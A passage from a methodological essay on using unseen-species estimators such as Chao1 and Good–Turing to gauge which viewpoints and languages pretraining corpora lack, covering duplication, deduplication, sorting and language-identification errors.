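Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, used the same formula for ideas from GPT-4, again for products under $50 for college students. They replaced the raters with software that treated two ideas as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.8, a threshold they chose by trial. A travel sewing kit and a clothing repair kit scored 0.82 and counted as one idea, while a heated mug and a desk lamp scored 0.36.

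*Prompting Diverse Ideas* had GPT-4 produce about 1,200 ideas per session, with five sessions for each of two prompts. With a basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, from which the paper estimates a total of about 3,700 ideas. The other prompt told the model to list ideas, then make them bolder and more different, and then describe them. It led to 11.7% repeats and an estimated total of about 4,700.

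GPT-4's higher totals aren't comparable with the 2,115 for students, because 70% of raters and a cosine of 0.8 are different tests of whether two ideas are the same. GPT-4 could also see its earlier ideas as it worked, which probably helped it avoid repeating them. Fewer repeats make the formula's total larger, whether or not the model could produce more ideas. Meincke and colleagues also found that students' ideas were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.243 compared with 0.377 for the model's baseline.

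Meincke and colleagues caution that their method estimates how many ideas a particular technique can produce, not how many exist. Kornish and Ulrich make the same point using the example of surgical instruments, where schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would each draw on a different set of ideas. An estimate for a pretraining corpus would likewise leave out structural zeros, the viewpoints that had no chance of appearing in it.

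### Are themes there to be found?

Some researchers reject the idea that there is a number to estimate. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke argue that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them already in the data. In their approach, reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher can split, merge, rename or abandon categories at any stage, and another researcher might reasonably create different ones. Since a new interpretation is always possible, there is no fixed number of themes for a sample to exhaust.

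They also suspect that many studies report early saturation because of their methods. Broad categories fill up quickly. If researchers take their themes from the questions they asked, every interview will cover the same themes, and saturation becomes "virtually inevitable".

However, Braun and Clarke accept that saturation is coherent in research where several people apply one codebook (a written set of categories and rules for using them) and check that they agree. One reply, then, is to state every estimate relative to a codebook. In the meat example, the claim would be that at least four more arguments remain unseen under these rules for telling arguments apart, which is different from a claim about how many views on meat exist. Social scientists sometimes reason this way already. *Saturation in qualitative research* distinguishes four meanings of the term, one of which concerns categories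 set in advance. *Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data* defines saturation as the point where the themes found so far match a target set.

The reply works only if the codebook gives rules for deciding whether two statements match and leaves the list of categories open. If the codebook lists every category, an unseen species estimator isn't needed, because anyone can count the categories that have no statements. Sorting statements without a list is harder. When Nie and colleagues gave people a list of opinions and asked which one a text expressed, they were right 90.6% of the time, compared with 44.0% when they had to count the opinions without a list. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since counting requires several correct judgements in a row, but the gap is large.

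Part of Braun and Clarke's objection also still holds. People write codebooks with familiar views in mind, so an unfamiliar view may end up in the nearest existing category. A coder who had never heard of the rule about the first catch might file it under conservation or superstition. It would then add to the count of a common type instead of appearing as a singleton, which would lower the estimate of what is missing. Coders are most likely to make this mistake with the viewpoints they know least about.

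Guest and colleagues also point out that people may agree with themes they don't mention. The counts therefore describe what people said rather than what they think.

### Pretraining corpora

No published study appears to have applied an unseen species estimator to the viewpoints in a pretraining corpus, so there is not even a rough estimate of how many viewpoints any language model's training data lacks.

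The work on interviews and product ideas shows that the calculation is possible once someone has sorted the items, but those researchers had the advantage of asking everyone the same question, so they could treat every answer as an item. Most documents in a corpus are irrelevant to any given moral question, so a researcher would first have to find the relevant ones. A search for familiar words or arguments would tend to miss unfamiliar positions before the counting began.

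Sorting would also take much more work. Kornish and Ulrich calculated that having three raters compare every pair of ideas within their five sets, about 200,000 pairs, would take 2,500 hours. At the same pace, comparing the 50 million or so pairs in a sample of 10,000 statements on one question would take 625,000 hours. Matching each statement to an open codebook would require far fewer decisions. Language models could make most of them, but any systematic errors they made would affect the sorting.

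## Which assumptions fail on web text?

Kestemont and colleagues call Chao1 a "universally valid" lower bound on the number of types in any large, partly sampled collection, such as stone tools, coins or words. The bound holds for any mix of common and rare types, but the proof requires that items be independent and correctly sorted and counted, and it covers only types that had some chance of appearing. When web text breaks these conditions, Chao1 can fall far below the true number of types or exceed it.

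How much this matters depends on which population the researcher is studying. If a researcher draws 10,000 statements at random from a finished corpus, the draws are independent whatever the corpus contains. If the statements are also sorted correctly into positions, Chao1 gives a sound minimum for the number of positions in that corpus. But a position missing from the sample may still be in the corpus, and then it isn't missing from the training data. In the invented example with 60 positions, all 18 estimated unseen positions could be elsewhere in the corpus.

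To estimate what the corpus itself lacks, the researcher must treat the whole corpus as a sample of everything people have published, but it is not a random sample. Suppose the 10,000 statements are now everything a corpus contains on one moral question, still with 12 singletons and 4 doubletons.

### Copies that look like separate sightings

Newspapers print the same agency story, people quote each other, and spammers and automated accounts post one message thousands of times. Crawlers also save the same page month after month. Eriksson discusses a survey of tropical fish in which several divers may have reported the same fish, making some repeat sightings "illusory". Thirty monthly captures of one blog post are illusory repeats in the same way.

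A single extra copy distorts Chao1 the most, because it turns a singleton into a doubleton. Suppose each statement in the example had a 50% chance of being reprinted once. On average, six of the singletons would become doubletons and one of the original four doubletons would stay a doubleton. With f1 = 6 and f2 = 7, the estimate drops from 18 unseen positions to about 2.6, although nobody has found a new position.

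Mass copying is less harmful. If half of the statements had instead gone viral and gained hundreds of copies each, six singletons and one doubleton would be left on average, and the estimate would still be 6²/(2 × 1) = 18. Halving the singletons cuts their square to a quarter, and the doubletons also fall to a quarter because each one remains only if neither of its two statements goes viral. So an automated account that posts one message ten thousand times may distort Chao1 less than local papers that reprint each other once.

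The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass has no such protection. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) analyse a sequence in which each item usually repeats the one before it and is otherwise a fresh draw from a huge set of equally common types. If the chance of a fresh draw is at most a quarter, Good–Turing puts the missing mass at no more than a quarter on average, because an item can be a singleton only if it differs from its neighbours. Yet when there are many more types than items, the true missing mass is at least three quarters. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the error.

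Good–Turing sets one item aside and checks whether its type appears anywhere else. Pananjady and colleagues also set aside the item's neighbours, so a type that appears only in a single run of repeats still counts as having turned up once. The average squared error is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of items divided by the time the sequence takes to become nearly independent of its past. In tests on simulated sequences and natural text, the method could do much better than Good–Turing.

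Copies of a text are rarely next to each other on the web, since two hundred different sites may reprint the same story. A researcher would instead have to set aside everything with the same origin. This is similar to using Chao2 with each source as a sampling unit, since duplicates within a unit no longer affect the estimate.

In the example, suppose that two of the doubletons each come from a single agency story that two papers printed, and that a position with 40 statements comes entirely from one automated account. If we count sources instead of statements, all three positions are singletons. Then f1 = 15 and f2 = 2, and the minimum rises from 18 to about 56.

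The hard part is deciding what counts as a source. Websites are easy to identify, but syndicated text appears on many of them, and tracing each statement to its first author is rarely possible. Sampling by website would at least deal with repetition within a site. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that this is feasible at scale. They sorted the domains in Common Crawl into six tiers by how well other sites link to them, sampled domains from each tier, and then sampled pages within each of those domains, which gave them 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains. They deliberately oversampled the well-linked tiers, so anyone using this design would need to apply Chao2 to each tier separately.

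### Counts that deduplication has changed

Deduplication removes many illusory sightings, but it compares wording and ignores where a text came from. Suppose each of the four doubletons in the example consists of two identical texts. Deduplication turns them into singletons, so f1 = 16 and f2 = 0. Chao1's ordinary formula would then require dividing by zero, so the usual substitute, which Chiu also uses, is f1(f1 − 1)/2. This gives 16 × 15/2 = 120 unseen positions, up from 18 before deduplication. If only two of the four pairs were identical, the ordinary formula would give 49.

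The estimate jumps because doubletons are the evidence that rare positions tend to turn up again, and without any, sampling looks as if it has barely begun. The switch to another formula doesn't cause the jump, since a version of the substitute that also works when there are doubletons, f1(f1 − 1)/(2 × (f2 + 1)), gives 13 for the original counts.

Whether 120 is too high depends on how the duplicates arose. If each pair was one page that the crawler saved twice, there was only one sighting, and 18 was too low. If two people independently posted the same proverb or verse to make the same point, deduplication has deleted a real sighting, and 120 is too high. Form letters are harder to classify because five hundred people who post the same letter have each chosen to endorse a view, but they all got it from one organiser.

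Other steps in building a corpus push the estimate down. The same problem occurs in biology, where some software cleans DNA data by discarding sequences that appear only once (singletons), since many are errors. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, argue that both estimators give meaningless results on such data. If every singleton were removed, Chao1 would estimate that nothing is missing. A web filter that tends to remove unusual text would also lower the estimate, but by less.

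*Richness estimation in microbiome data obtained from denoising pipelines* points out that the software is meant to identify individual sequences, not to estimate how many kinds there are, so discarding singletons is not a fault. Users can also change the setting to keep singletons. Similarly, developers deduplicate web text to train models efficiently and have no reason to preserve f1 and f2. They could fix this by logging each copy they remove, with its address and date, so that researchers can later count distinct sources.

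The researcher also needs counts from before the final mix. If the mix repeats a high-scoring document seven times, as in the Olmo 3 example, a position stated only in that document would be counted seven times and left out of both f1 and f2.

### Mistakes in sorting

Suppose the person or program that sorts the 10,000 statements mistakes ten oddly worded statements of common positions for new positions, an error rate of one in a thousand. There are now 22 singletons, and the Chao1 estimate of unseen positions rises from 18 to 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5. At an error rate of one in a hundred, there would be 112 singletons and an estimate of 1,568. Human readers and language models make far more mistakes than this when they count opinions in a paragraph, although that is a harder task. The same arithmetic applies to rare languages, because programs that guess a text's language also make occasional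 mistakes.

Biologists have tested how much errors can inflate these estimates by sequencing a mixture whose contents they already know. A table in *Pipeline for amplifying and analyzing amplicons of the V1–V3 region* reports results for a mixture with 20 types of bacteria. The raw data appeared to contain 734 types, and Chao's estimator put the total at 21,676. The estimate fell to 41 with singletons removed, and to 23 with doubletons removed as well. Removing them worked because nearly all the rare types were errors, which the biologists could know only because they had made the mixture.

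Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, offer a correction for cases where the truth is unknown. It ignores the observed singletons and works out how many there should be from the types seen two, three and four times. The argument is the one behind Chao1, moved up a step. Where Chao1 uses f1 and f2 to put a minimum on f0, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also allows f2 and f3 to put a minimum on f1, which is about 2 × f2²/(3 × f3). A further term, which uses f4, corrects for the amount by which this minimum tends to fall short:

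estimated f1 = 2 × f2²/(3 × f3) + 2 × f2 × (f2/(3 × f3) − f3/(4 × f4))

They applied it to virus DNA from pig faeces, where 8,025 of the 8,833 apparent types were singletons. With f2 = 605, f3 = 129 and f4 = 41, the formula gives 2,831 singletons, and the estimated total falls from 62,057 types to 10,261. Two other methods for handling the same errors gave totals of 1,990 and 846,113, so the estimate still depends heavily on the choice of correction.

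The correction would be hard to apply to opinions because it needs reliable values for f2, f3 and f4, which are very small in a sample like the invented one. If three positions appeared three times and two appeared four times, the formula would give about 4 singletons and a Chao1 estimate of 2 unseen positions. If only two positions appeared three times instead, it would give nearly 9 singletons and an estimate of 9 unseen positions.

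The correction also assumes that false types are nearly all singletons, as they are when a machine misreads DNA at random. But a language model that mistakes sarcasm for a separate position will probably do so every time, which creates a false type with dozens of statements. Sorters also make the opposite mistake when they file an unfamiliar view under the nearest familiar one. This removes real singletons, doubletons and tripletons together, so the formula has nothing left to recover them from.

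Chiu and Chao also suggest a way to detect errors. In their simulations, the number of true singletons eventually fell as the sample grew, because rare species turned up a second time. When one individual in ten was misclassified, the number of singletons kept rising. For opinions, a rise could come from errors or from a very long tail of rare positions, which can keep the number of singletons growing even without errors. Corbet noticed that singletons stayed a roughly constant share of the species he had found, so their number grew as he found more species.

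A simpler fix is to have several people reread every singleton and doubleton, which means 30 statements in the example with ten mistakes. This would catch most of the false singletons, which distort the estimate most, but finding rare views misfiled under common ones would require rereading the other 9,970 statements.

### Positions that could not have appeared

None of these estimators can count structural zeros. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, remarks that analysts usually dismiss uncatchable animals by saying that the estimate covers only "the observable portion of the population". For a corpus, the unobservable portion is much of what people want to know about. Applied to an English-only corpus, Chao1 gives at best a lower bound on the number of positions that people have expressed in English, on pages that the crawler could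 reach and the filters would keep.

A related problem affects positions that could have appeared but were unlikely to. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict almost the same data from populations of very different sizes. Statisticians call the size non-identifiable in this case, meaning that even a very large sample may not be enough to tell which model is right.

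In one of Link's examples, trappers visit a site five times, and some animals are easier to catch than others. Two standard curves, the logit-normal and the beta, can describe how the chance of capture varies. For every 100 animals that the trappers catch at least once, the curves predict:

| Times caught | Logit-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
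| 4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Never (implied) | 83 | 156 |

The trappers see only the first five rows, and no realistic amount of trapping would distinguish between figures that close. In another example, with six visits, two models predict exactly the same catches but imply 22 and 15 unseen animals. Every animal in that example has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point, so the problem can arise even when no animal is almost impossible to catch.

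Chao2 is consistent with all four models. It gives a minimum of about 25 unseen animals in the five-visit example and about 10 in the six-visit one. In this sense a lower bound is more robust than a model, but 25 is far below 156.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied to Link with a criterion for when the counts determine the total, given a chosen family of curves. This helps if there is a good reason to choose one family, as there might be for a well-studied animal, but nobody has such a reason for opinions. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, show that when the analyst leaves the curve unspecified, estimates settle at the highest lower bound the data can support, which may still be below the true total.

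A big enough sample can at least raise that bound. Suppose 1,000 types appear once and 500 appear twice. If all types are equally common, another 1,000 are unseen, which matches the Chao1 estimate. Daley and Smith (2016) note in *Better lower bounds for missing species* that the same two counts also fit a population of 4,000 types whose rates follow an exponential distribution, with 2,000 unseen. The number of types seen three times would help distinguish the two populations, since it should be about 167 in the first and 250 in the second.

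Daley and Smith therefore extend Chao's bound to use as many counts as the sample can support, though the result is still only a minimum. For Corbet's butterflies, using counts up to four raises that minimum from 94 unseen species to about 131. They designed the method for samples of millions of DNA sequences, and small errors in the counts can change its results a lot, so it would suit a whole corpus better than a few thousand statements.

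### A population that changes

Corpora combine crawls from many years, during which people take up new positions and drop old ones. If sightings are independent, Chao1 still gives a minimum for the number of positions that people expressed at some time during that period, because its proof depends only on each position's total rate of appearance over the whole period. That minimum doesn't apply to today, because some of the 60 positions may have no supporters left. Forecasts are affected more, since the Good–Toulmin formula can't account for a position that nobody held when the sample ended. Estimating each year separately would show how fast the set of positions changes, but the counts would be smaller.

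The usual formula also assumes that far more text exists than anyone has collected, but a crawler may already have most of the statements on well-linked sites about a question. If the corpus holds half of all the statements that exist, the adjustment for manuscripts, which survive in limited numbers, gives 12²/(2 × 4 + 12) ≈ 7 unseen positions instead of 18. Chao and Colwell describe a similar adjustment for plots of land that ecologists survey only once. Both adjustments require knowing what share of the population is in the sample, which is hard to establish for the web.

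AI-written text is a more recent change. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of Common Crawl pages with a reasonable amount of text contained some AI-written or AI-edited text (95% interval 22.9–24.4%). The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures are adjusted for detector errors, which vary by language and type of site.

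AI-generated text can add statements without adding people who hold the views. If 24% of statements came from AI and all of them repeated common positions, a sample with 10,000 human statements would contain about 13,158 in total. The estimated missing mass would fall from 0.12% to 0.09%, so coverage would seem to improve even though the sample contained no new human views. Chao1 wouldn't change, since the numbers of views seen once (f1) and twice (f2) would be the same.

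AI text that touches on rare positions does affect Chao1. If it restated three of the twelve singletons once each, the estimate would fall from 18 to about 6. If it instead added three positions that nobody holds, perhaps in an automatically generated list of arguments, the estimate would rise to 28. Rare positions may be especially exposed to AI text. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least connected tier, which includes personal sites and local organisations, compared with 11.6% in the most connected. A view that only one small community holds is more likely to appear on a site in the least connected tier.

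Not all AI-generated text should be excluded. Someone may use AI to polish an essay that states a sincere belief, and a model can learn a position from AI text as well as from human text. Whether to count AI text depends on whether researchers want to know which positions the corpus contains or which human views it lacks. For human views, the simplest fix is to use crawls from before 2022 as a baseline, although they lack any view first expressed since then. Removing the pages that a detector flags is riskier, because a few wrongly removed singletons could change the estimate a great deal. Researchers can use the detector's known error rates to correct an overall percentage, but not to identify which pages it misclassified.

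### The order of repairs

The order of the repairs matters because each one changes the counts that the next one uses. A researcher would need to trace copies to their sources before anyone deduplicates the text, then sort the statements, reread the rare types, and finally apply a formula.

| Assumption | How web text breaks it | Effect on Chao1 | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings are independent | Reprints, quotations, spam, repeated crawls | Usually too low, especially when statements gain one extra copy | Count sources with Chao2 |
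| Counts are intact | Deduplication merges real sightings | Too high | Keep a log of removed copies |
| | Filters remove rare text | Usually too low | Count before filtering and mixing |
| Sorting is correct | New wording counted as a new position | Too high | Reread all rare types; Chiu and Chao's correction for very large samples |
| | Unfamiliar views filed under familiar ones | Usually too low | Reread a sample of the common types |
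| Every type can appear | Views that are unwritten, uncrawled or always filtered out | Too low by an unknown amount | None from the counts; needs an external list |
| Rare types are about equally rare | Some positions are far rarer than others | Too low, but still a valid minimum | Use higher counts, as Daley and Smith do |
| The population is fixed | People change their views | A minimum for the whole period, not for today | Estimate each year separately |
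| | AI text adds statements without adding holders of views | Either direction | Compare with crawls from before 2022 |
| Sampling leaves the population almost unchanged | The crawler may have collected much of what exists | Too high | Adjust for the share collected, if known |

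## How many languages are missing, and how well is that known?

Missing languages are the easiest gap to measure in a pretraining corpus, because linguists have already compiled lists of languages. A researcher can check which listed languages appear in the corpus, without having to estimate the unseen ones from those seen only once or twice. In *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?*, Mbengue, Monnin and colleagues (2026) define a missing language as one that an atlas of written languages includes but the data lacks.

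Checking a corpus against a catalogue of languages shows which ones are missing, whereas Chao1 only estimates how many. It also avoids most of the assumptions that web text violates, since the sample doesn't have to be random and duplicate pages hardly matter. The check also finds structural zeros, which are languages that had no chance of being sampled, such as every language but English in an English-only corpus. But the catalogue has to be complete, and somebody has to recognise each language in the corpus.

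The number of languages in the world is known fairly well. *GlobLingDiv* (Zeh, Essfors and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ethnologue, the usual catalogue, estimates 7,164 languages. It adds that sources give conflicting totals because linguists don't agree on where to draw the line between a language and a dialect. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (Pava, Mullaney and colleagues) sorts 7,829 languages by how well computers support them. These totals differ by less than 10%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about which languages a corpus contains.

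### Two thousand "invisible" languages

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared 7,613 languages from Ethnologue with what exists online. They gave each language two scores. Vitality combines the number of first-language speakers with a standard scale of how securely a language passes from one generation to the next. Digitality combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, an archive of language resources, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. Splitting the languages into high and low on each score gives four categories:

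| Category | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

The shares add up to 102%, which is more than rounding can easily explain. Khanna and Li write that "high" means above the median. At most half of all languages can be above the median, yet Strongholds and Invisible Giants together make up 60%. They divide their charts at zero on standardised scores, so the actual cut-off may have been the mean.

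Under either cut-off, an Invisible Giant is a language whose digital score is low relative to its high vitality, so it may still have pages in Common Crawl. The 2,700 or so Fading Voices don't count as invisible, although Khanna and Li describe them as effectively absent from training data. The figure of 2,000 invisible languages is therefore not an estimate of how many languages are missing.

The abstract refers to "approximately 2,000 languages with millions of speakers". If that means millions each, it can't be right. With two million speakers each, these languages would have four billion speakers, over half of the 7.6 billion in Zeh and colleagues' data, even without the major world languages, which are all Strongholds. Khanna and Li find many Invisible Giants in Africa, where Zeh and colleagues count 2,180 languages and 1,345 million speakers, an average of about 617,000 speakers per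 language even with the largest languages included.

Later in the paper, Khanna and Li write that the 2,000 languages are "collectively spoken by millions", which is true but greatly understates the total, since Javanese, their opening example, has more than 69 million speakers alone. It is safer to say that about 2,000 languages have much less digital presence than their vitality would suggest, and that some of them have millions of speakers.

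### How much text each language has

Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages in each language, using a program called CLD2 to guess each page's main language. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 40.58% of pages were in English, 1.35% in Turkish, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic. The paper also cites a separate survey that counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.6%.

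English's share of the crawl is 0.4058, so the Hill number of order 2, a measure of the "effective" number of languages, can't exceed 1/0.4058², or about 6. By this measure, the crawl is no more diverse than a collection split evenly among six languages, however many rare ones it also contains.

Further down the list, a language's share of the web has little to do with how many people speak it. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of how well language models handle 30 languages, lists their shares of a crawl from earlier in 2026. The last two columns below apply those shares to a crawl of 2.2 billion pages, about the size of the latest one:

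| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 836,000 | 2,300 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 1,078,000 | 1,400 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 1,078,000 | 13 |
| Khmer | 17 | 0.009% | 198,000 | 12 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 2,200 | 6 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 66,000 | 5 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001% | 22,000 | 4 |
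| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 220,000 | 3 |

Icelandic and Fijian have about the same number of speakers, but Icelandic has 380 times as many pages. The program probably undercounts languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Khmer, so some of these gaps are smaller than they look.

Corpus builders who set out to cover many languages find far more than 30. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a corpus that combines Common Crawl text with existing multilingual datasets, covers 2,282 languages, and FineWeb-2, another open corpus, covers more than 1,000. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) processed about 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive and detected 1,172 languages in them using GlotLID, a program that can recognize 2,102 combinations of language and script.

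The number missing then depends on how much text a language needs before it counts as present:

| Collection | What counts as present | Languages present | Missing, out of 7,164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCAD-2000 | Any text | 2,282 | 4,882 |
| DCAD-2000 | Rated high- or medium-resource | 155 | 7,009 |
| Infini-News | At least one article | 1,172 | 5,992 |
| Infini-News | At least 1,000 articles | 280 | 6,884 |
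| Infini-News | At least 10,000 articles | 166 | 6,998 |

(The last column assumes that every language found is on Ethnologue's list. If some aren't, slightly more are missing.)

So even a corpus built for breadth lacks about two thirds of the world's languages, and it has very little text in all but a few hundred of the rest. Many of the missing languages probably have no digital text for a larger crawl to find. Pava and colleagues count 3,996 languages with no sign of digital support, meaning no digital content and no tools for typing or displaying them. They also note that some communities may choose not to develop a writing system.

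The missing languages also tend to cluster in certain countries. Zeh and colleagues scored each country from 1 to 5 on how well computers support the languages its people speak. The United States, Australia and the Netherlands scored 4.99, while Vanuatu, one of the most linguistically diverse countries, scored 1.66. Across countries, greater linguistic diversity went with weaker support (a rank correlation of −0.47). The missing languages are therefore not a random sample, and a researcher can't assume that the languages in a corpus are typical of the rest.

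### Why counts of rare languages are unreliable

These counts all come from software that identifies each page's language, because a billion pages are too many for people to read. Even a very accurate program can be wrong about nearly every page it assigns to a rare language.

Suppose a corpus has a billion pages, and 100 of them, or one in 10 million, are in a certain language. A program labels all 100 correctly, but it also gives that label to one in every 100,000 pages in other languages. Because almost all of the billion pages are in other languages, it mislabels about 10,000 of them. Only about 1% of the 10,100 pages with the label are correctly labelled. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be as low as the language's share of the corpus, one in 10 million.

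The same program would label 10,000 pages as being in the language even if the corpus had none, so a count of thousands isn't evidence that a rare language is present. Someone who speaks the language could check by reading a random sample of the labelled pages. If 1% of the labels were correct, reading 300 pages would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one real one.

Real error rates vary by language. Common Crawl's program labels only about one page in a million as Fijian, so it can't be mislabelling pages as Fijian more often than that. But errors at that rate would account for every page it labels Fijian.

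Caswell and colleagues showed in 2020 that poor language identification spoils datasets for languages with little text. Kreutzer and colleagues found in 2022 that many large datasets have inaccurate language labels.

In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of language identification on web text. They took pages from Common Crawl and an existing multilingual corpus, and asked more than eighty volunteers, most of them language researchers, to highlight the text in languages they knew. Cleaning left 373,230 lines in 109 languages. They then tested eight language identification programs on these lines and on five older test sets.

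They scored the programs by F1, which combines two things: how many of the lines given a label deserve it, and how many of a language's lines get the right label. A perfect score is 100. GlotLID, which covers more languages than any of the others, scored as follows on the languages it knows:

| Test text | Languages | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translations (FLORES+) | 204 | 96.5 |
| Bible translations | 927 | 93.0 |
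| Professional translations (SmolSent) | 67 | 91.4 |
| Social media posts | 62 | 85.8 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 366 | 84.4 |
| Web pages (CommonLID) | 96 | 68.6 |

GlotLID's score on Bible translations is high partly because it learned most rare languages from the Bible. CLD2, the program behind Common Crawl's statistics, did better on web pages, with 79.3, but it can identify only 68 of the 109 languages, so it can't report pages in the other 41 even if the crawl contains them. CommonLingua, a newer program, also scores 79, according to Lazzaroni and colleagues.

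These scores probably still overstate how well the programs perform. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing programs to find pages for the volunteers to read, so text that no program recognises was unlikely to get into the test. For this reason, some volunteers had few documents to work on during the project's annotation events. Rare languages are also much more common in the test than on the web. An average language supplies almost 1% of the lines in CommonLID, compared with 0.00001% of the pages in the example above.

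Across all the test sets, GlotLID's average false positive rate for 1,351 languages was 0.006%, the lowest in the comparison but still six times the rate in the example. At that rate, the program would add 60,000 false pages to the 100 real ones, and a speaker would have to read about 1,800 pages for the same 95% chance of finding a real one. The rate on an actual crawl could be lower, because most web pages are in languages that the program identifies well, or higher, because many pages are messier than the test sentences.

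Lazzaroni and colleagues ran both GlotLID and CommonLingua on their news archive, which shows how far apart two good programs can be:

| Language | Articles according to GlotLID | Articles according to CommonLingua |
|---|---|---|
| English | 506.8 million | 521.3 million |
| Yoruba | 41,548 | 26,036 |
| Tibetan | 17,384 | 19,030 |
| Sakha | 10,150 | 35,115 |
| Javanese | 8,035 | 49,112 |
| Eastern Mari | 6,612 | 66,556 |
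| Dhivehi | 3,249 | 3,320 |

They agree closely on English but differ by a factor of ten on Eastern Mari, a language spoken in Russia. They also agree on Dhivehi, the rarest language in the table, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference on Eastern Mari. Dhivehi and Tibetan use scripts that few other languages share, which makes them hard to confuse with other languages.

A program that has no label for a language tends to label it as a close relative, which *GlotLID* (2023) calls an "out-of-model cousin" error. CommonLingua has only 334 labels, so some of its extra Javanese articles may be in languages it has no label for. Such errors can hide both the presence of an unlisted language and the absence of its relative, because pages in the unlisted language are added to the relative's count.

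CommonLingua can identify 334 languages, and it found 331 of them in the archive. A catalogue of the world's languages lists more than 6,800 others, which the program could not have reported even if they were there. A researcher who didn't consult a catalogue might conclude that the archive was almost complete.

### What a language count shows about viewpoints

A corpus can contain a language without containing the views of the people who speak it. Religious texts are the only training material for many rare languages, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID, a language identification tool, is biased towards selecting religious text from the web. A corpus may therefore gain a language by adding a translated Bible, which expresses few positions that the English text lacks. Pava and colleagues note that many communities see these translations as a reminder of missionaries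 and colonial rule.

Dialects raise a similar problem, since developers usually digitise only the dominant form of a language. Even native speakers sometimes disagree about where one variety ends and another begins. In CommonLID, volunteers gave two different labels to 2,043 lines, and for 1,218 of these both labels were varieties of Arabic. A catalogue with a single entry for Arabic would not show which dialects are missing, but listing every dialect would require distinctions that neither people nor programs can draw reliably.

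A corpus can contain a lot of text in a language but very little from some of the places where it is spoken. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), an audit of the FineWeb corpora by language and region, found only 562 documents in French from the Caribbean island of Saint-Martin. Counting missing languages would not reveal this gap, because French is one of the best-represented languages on the web. Similarly, if the fishing community that refuses to sell the first catch speaks English, its view could be missing from a corpus with hundreds of millions of English pages.

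Conversely, a corpus may include a community's opinions even if it lacks the community's language, because people often write in a language other than their first. In the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa, the main regional languages other than English account for at most 5% of each region's documents in the full FineWeb release. Most of the rest are in English. Some of those English documents presumably express local views, but the audit can't show how many because it counts documents by language and place, not by the opinions they express.

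When a language is missing, the loss depends on how much of what its speakers know or believe is found in no other language. Khanna and Li argue that leaving out these languages erases whole systems of knowledge, but they measured the amount of text, not its content. The survey of medicinal plants mentioned earlier comes closer to measuring this loss. It found that more than 75% of the uses were unique to one language.

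If we treat each language as a sampling unit, the unique uses are singletons, and Chao2 gives a rough estimate of how many more uses other languages might hold. At least 9,371 of the 12,495 uses are singletons and at most 3,124 are doubletons (uses found in two languages), so the minimum number of unrecorded uses is about 9,371²/(2 × 3,124), or 14,000. This minimum would be sound only if the researchers had chosen the languages at random and recorded everything that speakers knew. The estimate would be too high if some uses look unique only because nobody asked speakers of other languages about them.

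Medicinal uses also depend on which plants grow nearby, so they may be more local than moral views. People in many places can independently decide that breaking a promise is wrong. No comparable survey seems to exist for value positions, so there is no good way to convert the number of missing languages into a number of missing viewpoints.

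## Can value positions be checked against surveys and unfiltered data?

Nobody has compiled a catalogue of value positions like those for languages. Researchers can still identify missing positions by comparing a corpus with surveys of what people believe, with the text that filters removed, or with a second list of positions gathered from interviews. But surveys cover only the positions their designers thought to ask about, and the removed text includes only what a crawler had already collected.

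### From survey answers to shares of text

The best-known survey of values is the World Values Survey, which releases a new wave every 5 to 10 years, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026). *ACE-Align* (2026) counts 44 questions on social values, 23 on ethical values and 12 on religious values in the seventh wave, and uses answers from 1,000 to 2,609 people in each of eleven countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues that surveys are still the best basis for comparing values across countries, because sources such as everyday speech cover too few countries and rarely include details about the speakers.

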